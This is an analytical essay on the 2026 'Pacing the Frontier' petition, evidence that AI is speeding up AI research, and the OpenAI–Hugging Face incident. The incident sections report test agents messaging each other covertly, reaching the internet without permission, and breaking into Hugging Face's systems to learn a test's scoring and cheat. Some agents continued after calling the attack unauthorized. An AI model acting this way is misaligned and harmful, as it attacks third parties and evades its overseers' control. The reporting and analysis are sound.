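The most visible change is who signed. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, contrasts a failed 2023 pause campaign by outsiders with a 2026 petition by frontline staff. That is broadly right, but insiders had signed earlier letters too. A few DeepMind researchers signed the pause letter, three chief executives signed the extinction statement, and the 2024 group consisted entirely of insiders. All four of the 2024 group's members who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, whereas in 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist signed under his own name, along with hundreds of researchers at competing companies.

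*Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees, who know more about unreleased models than any professor does, but the drawback is that they also stand to profit from those models. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who advised on the pause letter, had no jobs at frontier labs to protect.

The second change is that the signatories asked for the capacity to slow AI development, whereas the pause campaigners had asked for an immediate halt. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the statement the first letter of its kind that she found "meaningfully reasonable". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) compares the logic to preparing for a storm when the forecast gives it a 50 percent chance. The letters suggest that company employees sign more readily when a letter demands less of their employers. But six letters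 are a small sample, and by 2026 the employees had also seen much more capable models and a serious incident, which may have made them more willing to sign.

It is also harder to hold companies to a milder request. By the autumn of 2023, it was clear that the labs had not paused for six months. It will be much harder to tell when a company has failed at pacing, since almost any delay or extra test can be called pacing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the frontier companies had all adopted this "more anodyne term". By then OpenAI had paused some of its work and both it and Anthropic had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping AI development.

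The stated dangers also changed. The pause campaigners warned about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people and "loss of control of our civilization". They traced these dangers to a race to train ever larger models, so it made sense for the institute's staff to suggest limiting the compute used in a single training run. In 2026 the signatories worried about AI systems taking over AI research. Such a limit would not fully address that, because automated researchers might get more capability from the same compute.

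Skeptics see less of a difference. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, responded to Anthropic's June research with *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). It argues that the underlying concern is still the one from 2023, that people will lose control of AI, and it disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. The skeptics have a point about continuity. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, a month before the employees left the word "pause" out of their statement. But automated research is a specific way people could lose control, and outsiders can look for evidence of it, which they could hardly do with the open-ended questions in the 2023 letter.

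Finally, the employees addressed one government, whereas the pause campaigners had treated government as a fallback. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, responded on August 4. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter and said that AI needs "clear, mandatory rules of the road". He went further than the employees, who had not asked for mandatory rules.

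### Would more time have helped in 2023?

Amodei did not support the pause in 2023, and he still thinks it would have been a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers would have had almost nothing to study during the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and they were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

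Today's models do misbehave in these ways, which is why Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He concludes that slowing down makes sense now, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

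His change of mind is consistent with his essay from earlier in 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that much stronger action might become necessary but would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". A commenter quotes this line under *Anthropic’s Pause Is the Most Expensive Alarm*. A second reason to think extra time is more valuable now is that AI agents have become useful to safety researchers. Mowshowitz quotes one person who used to consider a slowdown pointless but now thinks six extra months might be decisive, because he has seen how much agents speed up the best alignment researchers he knows.

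Amodei's argument is much weaker as an account of what the 2023 campaigners wanted. They wanted the labs and independent experts to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check, rather than running experiments on GPT-4. They also wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on seven kinds of governance, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability rules and an auditing industry. Only one of the seven, public funding for technical safety research, depends much on having interesting models to study. The institute's staff said their "central hope" was to get the racing companies to coordinate.

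People could have started most of that work with the models of 2023. Some of it is also what the 2026 signatories say the world still lacks, since tracking compute is one obvious way to check whether a developer is keeping to a limit. Amodei's essay also gives a reason for slowing down now that applied equally three years ago, which is that society needs time for public deliberation.

Other work takes a long time however capable the models are. In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, argued that good enough information security could take years to build. He could not estimate how long the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would take. He wrote that if it were up to him alone, the world would pause AI development immediately, but he was less sure about a partial pause.

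There are still good reasons to doubt that the pause would have achieved much. The institute's staff conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Chips and algorithms would have kept improving in the meantime, so the labs might have made up part of the delay afterward. People writing safety protocols in 2023 would also have had to guess which failures to guard against. Amodei's point applies here, and even more to the supporters who wanted the time for alignment research on existing models.

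It is also uncertain whether a slowdown of a year or two would be enough now. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He and Amodei disagree partly because they apply different standards. In his September essay, Amodei claims that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland asks how long it would take to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Both could be right. But in his November essay, Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and to support that claim he needs a better answer to Lifland than he has given.

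Amodei is probably right that a month of slowdown would allow more alignment research today than in 2023. But he is wrong to suggest that there was little else to do with the time in 2023. Three more years of work on regulators, audits and tracking compute would have been very useful to the people who signed in July.

### Do staff letters work only when they press management?

According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common complaint about *Pacing the Frontier* was that its signatories wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for it, and a similar charge of posturing came from inside Google DeepMind. The complaint is based on a plausible theory that staff letters work through employees' power over their employer, since employees have very little power over anyone else.

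In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The number of signatures soon passed 700. Altman was back within five days, a faster result than any other letter about AI has had.

But in that letter, the employees sided with the chief executive against the nonprofit board that was supposed to oversee him, rather than pressing management. It worked because nearly everyone signed, the threat was credible, and the board could grant the demand quickly. A better example for the theory is from 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. *A Right to Warn* also pressed management, with much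 less success, and its 13 signatories could not threaten to bring any company to a halt.

So the deciding factor seems to be whether the signatories have leverage over someone who can give them what they want. The 2026 signatories were in a weak position by that measure. They did not threaten to resign, and most of their colleagues had not signed. Even a successful strike at one company would have slowed only that company, and no chief executive can deliver an international agreement. McCoy made this point when she praised the letter for asking the government to do what the labs could not do on their own.

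That is a good answer for the international part of the request, but the companies had the power to do some of the groundwork themselves. The employees could have asked their managers to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check whether it was keeping its commitments. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for the government or for any other company.

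## How close are the companies to automating AI research?

In July 2026, the signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. AI systems were already writing most of Anthropic's code and running many of its experiments, though people still decided which problems to work on. In November, outside investigators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. One group of forecasters now expects full automation of AI research in 2027. But nearly all the evidence comes from inside two companies, and Anthropic has kept much of its evidence secret.

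### What the companies had published by July

Anthropic published the most detailed account, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on June 4. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. In the essay, he and Favaro were more guarded, writing "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement and that it was not inevitable, although Scientific American reported the essay as a claim that AI may be "on the cusp" of it. Favaro and Clark did think it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, which is partly why they wanted a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development.

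Their best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines in production that its records attribute to Claude. People typed less than 20 percent, because the records miss some of Claude's lines and older automatic tools wrote some of the others. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

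Favaro and Clark also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is again a count of lines of code, and they call it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have had someone spend four years on them, so Claude did not save it four years of work.

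When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's strongest models, as without AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to distrust such polls. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty judging their own speed. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from before Mythos was announced, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

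In a more controlled test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The models can be compared fairly because they all did the same task. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading it as a gain in real training. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code they use for real models.

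### Can Claude choose what to do next?

Favaro and Clark concede that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. To measure its judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April.

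The selection favors the models, since the researcher chose badly at every moment in the set. On a second set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher mid-project doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so the 64 percent by itself is a poor guide to whether Claude should be in charge. It is still good evidence that the models are improving at these choices, although it relies on one Claude model's judgment of another.

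In April Anthropic had also let a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A problem with a clear score is also much easier to hand over to agents than most research.

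Favaro and Clark describe three futures. In the first, which they think is unlikely, progress stalls because judgment does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and check results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends only on compute. In June, they thought Anthropic was heading into the second.

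### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

If Claude writes 80 percent of the code, it is tempting to conclude that research goes five times faster. To see what is wrong with this, suppose that AI takes over a share *s* of the working time a project used to need and does that part *k* times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the project now needs (1 − s) + s/k of its original time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

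Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Favaro and Clark apply it to their own company. The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

| Share of working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI does that part 10 times faster | Speed-up if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Even the third row would overstate the speedup for a company where AI writes 80 percent of the code, because engineers also spend time in meetings, reading results and waiting for experiments. If coding took 40 percent of their time and AI did 80 percent of it ten times faster, *s* would be 0.32 and their work overall would go only 1.4 times faster. People also have to check the code, and Favaro and Clark say that this review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026)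 summarizes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software because of the same bottleneck.

The last column is less reassuring. Going from 80 to 95 percent raises the limit from 5 to 20, so a company could automate most of its work with modest results and then speed up very quickly as it automated the last human tasks. A forecast based on the early gains would be much too low.

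The formula also assumes that research keeps needing the same mix of work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the mix stayed fixed, then even instant coding could only double the researcher's output, and there would be no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Either much of the extra code adds little to research, or people have changed how they work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and found that every economic model he tried implied that Anthropic's researchers had sped up by more than a factor of two. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's note offers a more mundane explanation, that people now test more ideas, with less effort on each, and find good ones about as often as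 before.

### What the companies have reported since

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. This measures effort, including time agents spend on work that fails. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

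In November, OpenAI published results by type of task in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. All these percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. Researchers who come to trust the agents will probably give them harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents did more of the research.

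Anthropic's September estimate was closer to what an outsider would want to know. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That growth is more striking than the August level. As the first row of the table shows, a share of 26 percent would give a speed-up of only about 1.3, but this calculation is based on the assumption that Claude did not help at all with the other 74 percent, which is clearly wrong.

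### METR's investigation

The strongest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

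Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigators used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

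METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It is much less confident in its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. News reports tended to omit the second caveat. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presented the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

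Outsiders can't check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and METR was at least free to publish its overall conclusions. But even the investigators who saw the evidence wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public data are even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) finds the result unsurprising but grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

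The investigation also gives a reason not to rely on the companies' own summaries. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the company had already passed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence may have been true, but it sounded much more certain than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the employees who signed the statement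 two weeks later were describing an acceleration already well under way at Anthropic.

### What a doubling would mean

Doubling overall progress is a much bigger change than doubling each researcher's output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find algorithms that get more out of it. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for other assumptions.

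Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their thinking does not speed up the discovery of algorithms by the same amount. In the simple model Cotra uses, labor and experiment compute matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Discovering algorithms two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to about ten because new ideas take more work to find once the easy ones are gone. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is consistent with her estimate, but METR has criticized this kind of self-report.

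Cotra's figure is in tension with Anthropic's own data. By the formula above, AI must take over at least 90 percent of the working time to speed up labor tenfold, even if it does that part instantly. A month or two before METR finished, Claude was leading 26 percent of the work. Both figures could be right if Claude does most of the labor on projects that people nominally lead. Alternatively, progress may not have doubled, or experiment compute may matter less than Cotra assumes, in which case a smaller gain in labor would be enough to double progress. The estimates from inside the company are too rough to show which explanation is right, but the redacted evidence might.

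### When could full automation arrive?

The AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's forecasting group, changed its forecasts because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the report implies AI is making progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. The forecasters all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

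The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgment gives the summer of 2027, and extending Anthropic's data on how much work Claude leads gives late 2027. Employees' reports of their productivity give the middle of 2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027, though the date moves later if the model must also match the slower progress of last May. The results agree fairly well, but the methods are less independent than they look, because every date except the one from employees' reports depends on either METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, and several assume that a short, steep trend will continue.

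The same group's forecasts have moved in both directions before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace the group had predicted in its "AI 2027" scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group deserves credit for publishing its misses, but if one report can move its forecast this far, the forecast could easily move again.

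Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project's forecast is now earlier than both OpenAI's target of March 2028 and the end-2028 date in Clark's forecast from May. A reasonable reading is that full automation in 2027 is a serious possibility, and that anyone planning for it should not count on having until 2029.

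### Will progress run away?

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating, but each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement takes 20 percent more work than the one before. If each one also makes research 30 percent faster, the next will arrive in 92 percent of the time (1.2/1.3), and the intervals will keep shrinking. If each one makes research only 10 percent faster, the next will take 109 percent of the time, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing more and more of the work. The dispute about runaway progress is largely about which case is closer to reality, and nobody has measured this well.

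Compute is the most obvious limit on how much automation can speed up AI research. An AI system can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running them requires chips, and a training run that takes weeks on a given set of chips won't finish sooner because AI planned it quickly. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher there reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from agents. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected in February that growth in both training compute and human staff would slow.

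But better AI also helps pay for more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Chip factories and power stations still take time to build, but AI can also find ways to get more from the same chips, as in Anthropic's speed test. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too, so the public can see very little of the reasoning.

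The skeptics' case is strongest on research judgment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that most evaluations use tasks with easily checked answers, and that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and sent the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who unambiguously rejected them. Their objection to relying on easily checked tasks applies to most of the evidence from Anthropic, including the speed test and the index that METR used.

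Favaro and Clark anticipated a version of this argument. They reply that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which they say Claude already does well. They argue that if people choose the direction, which is a small part of the work, and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research. They add that judgment may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

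The first part of the reply convincingly explains why Anthropic could speed up a great deal without agents that can write a publishable paper. It does not show that the company could do without people, because under the formula, the work that only people can do limits the speed-up, however small its share. The suggestion that models will soon acquire judgment rests mainly on the next-step test, in which the best model still lost about four times out of five when the researcher had chosen well. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the main public evidence for a lasting human bottleneck will be gone.

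## What part did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident play?

Most of the evidence that AI research is speeding up is private. But a week before the statement came out, the public learned that OpenAI had lost control of some of its models. AI agents that the company was testing had left their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident probably brought the statement some signatures and a good deal of attention, but some signatories had already made the statement's argument months earlier. People still disagree about whether the incident shows a need for slower development or for better security.

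### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs for new research models found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. One internal team noticed some of this late that month. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. But the leaders of that response did not realize how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking ability.

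The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. By July 8, agents stuck on these tasks were exchanging messages again and looking for help outside OpenAI. They got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, July 11, and went deeper over the weekend.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew which model powered them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

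A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to check its own systems, and it linked them to the intrusion the next day. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but an unreleased research model had done most of it.

Reports differ on how long OpenAI took to notice the incident, because they count from different events. Forlini and The Decoder both give about a week, which fits the time between the end of the main attack on July 13 and the discovery on July 20. The delay was nine days counting from the first break-in at Hugging Face, and almost eight weeks counting from the agents' first unauthorized internet access on May 26.

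OpenAI first said that the agents were seeking the test's solutions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt explains that METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research concluded that hundreds of agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored so that answers obtained by cheating would pass. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scoring lacked the check they were trying to get around.

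### The damage and the missing safeguards

The agents did little harm considering how much access they had. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, or with the software it publishes. The incident did not harm OpenAI's customer data or products.

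Published counts of the other victims vary because they measure different things. Axios counted at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider, while The Decoder mentioned four platforms besides Hugging Face. Hugging Face is the only company whose platform OpenAI says the agents compromised. In an update on July 28, OpenAI said the agents had also used four individual accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. At Modal, the agents took over a customer's application. That may be one of the four, but OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI also found a few more accounts that its models had accessed during other tests, which it did not include in the four.

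OpenAI had run the test without several of its usual safeguards. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and removed the filters that block dangerous activity in its products. It also did not run the automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, although it used them on many other internal runs.

Reducing refusals makes sense in such a test, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. Leaving the agents unmonitored is much harder to justify. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it used lessons from this incident to improve those monitors, so the estimate is probably optimistic.

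### Why it alarmed people

The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and they pursued it by attacking real companies' systems, which nobody had told them to do. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considers this persistence the defining trait of the newest models, which will find a way to reach a goal if people leave one open, even by accident.

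OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its August report, so the public can't judge how hard the instructions pushed the agents to succeed. But the excerpts it published from their reasoning suggest that many of them could tell they were going too far. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another hesitated, then carried on after a different agent posted a go-ahead. Some refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical", but these refusals weren't enough to protect Hugging Face. The excerpts came out four weeks after the statement, so they can't have influenced the first signatories outside OpenAI.

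Some readers of the technology newsletter Platformer objected that a model has no intentions of its own and that any intent comes from the person who writes the prompt. Platformer replied that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but don't fully control them. That seems right, and the lack of full control is what worried people in the industry. Sam Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

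Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* finds Altman's surprise hard to understand, since people who study AI risk had predicted this kind of thing for years. The post also criticizes the argument that the incident is reassuring because it did so little harm, comparing it to a patient who learns they have early cancer and takes comfort in having only a mild cough. The comparison works only if the danger is growing. Models are getting better at hacking, but defenders can use them too.

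### Did the incident lead to the statement?

The timing suggests that the incident played a part, and Nolan described the letter as coming "in the wake of" the breach. But the statement does not mention the incident, and its main argument about automated AI research predates it. In his signatory's comment, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic pointed to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March. Anthropic made much the same argument in June. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the US and China. It came out on July 9, when the agents were already loose but nobody outside OpenAI could have known.

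It is unclear whether anyone signed the statement before July 21. A week is very little time to write a text, discuss the wording with OpenAI and collect more than 1,100 signatures at rival companies, so the organizers had probably started earlier. But a week could have been enough, since most of OpenAI's staff took only a few days to sign the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. If people outside OpenAI signed before July 21, they could not have known that its models had attacked anyone.

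The signatories' comments offer little evidence that the incident influenced them. Of the 70 comments in *Pacing the Frontier*, only the one by Walker Smith of Meta names it. A few others mention cyberattacks in general, but many more are about the speed of AI progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google, after three years of evaluating what AI models can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote code with some help from Claude a year ago and now writes none. Max Kaufmann, also of Anthropic, is "personally quite scared of the pace of progress".

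But the comments may understate the incident's influence. OpenAI's employees had an obvious reason not to bring up their employer's embarrassment in public, and Smith works for a competitor. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that "recent events" had shown that alignment needs more resources than people had thought. McCoy was very likely referring to the incident.

Observers mostly describe the incident as one cause among several. David Krueger guessed that many signatories felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". Peter Wildeford said that people building these systems were worried about the speed of progress, "especially after last week's incident". Axios put the incident third in a series of alarming disclosures. The first two came from Anthropic, which revealed in April that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security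 flaws that people had missed for almost two decades, and reported in June how much of its code Claude was writing.

Before the incident, Mowshowitz opposed forcing companies to slow down because he considered it premature, but he already wanted governments and companies to prepare the means to do so. Afterward, he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and solve some severe problems with its models. So the incident changed his mind about slowing down and made the preparation more urgent, but he would have supported the statement's request without it.

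The incident seems to have had more effect on OpenAI's leadership. The company halted some of its training, and Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He said society needs time to harden itself against new capabilities, which is a security argument, whereas the signatories were writing about automated research. Most likely, the statement's argument, and perhaps its text, existed before the incident, and the incident made it much easier for people to sign and for OpenAI to endorse the statement.

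### Slower development or better security?

Smith concluded that companies are not ready to handle such capable systems and need time to work on alignment and control. When METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, Platformer reported a new debate about whether lawmakers should speed up work on pacing mechanisms. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks would include "pacing capabilities when needed".

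Many security practitioners saw a more ordinary problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for people who defend computer networks, calls it "a classic containment failure". The article considers the hacking techniques mundane but the agent's unsupervised combination of them new. It recommends properly isolating test environments from the internet and from real credentials. It also cautions against overstating the incident, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and the strongest models could solve only 10 to 20 percent of the tasks in tests like ExploitGym.

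That last figure was already out of date. If OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, they had solved the other 700 at least once. Solving a task at least once is easier than solving it on a single attempt, and some of those solutions may have involved cheating, but the result does not suggest that the models were barely capable.

SANS Internet Storm Center also advised treating the disclosure as marketing until someone corroborated it. Many people shared this suspicion. Willison found the word "marketing" 81 times in a single online discussion, and replied that Hugging Face would have to be part of the conspiracy. The suspicion is no longer reasonable, because Hugging Face has since published its own technical account and outside investigators have read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

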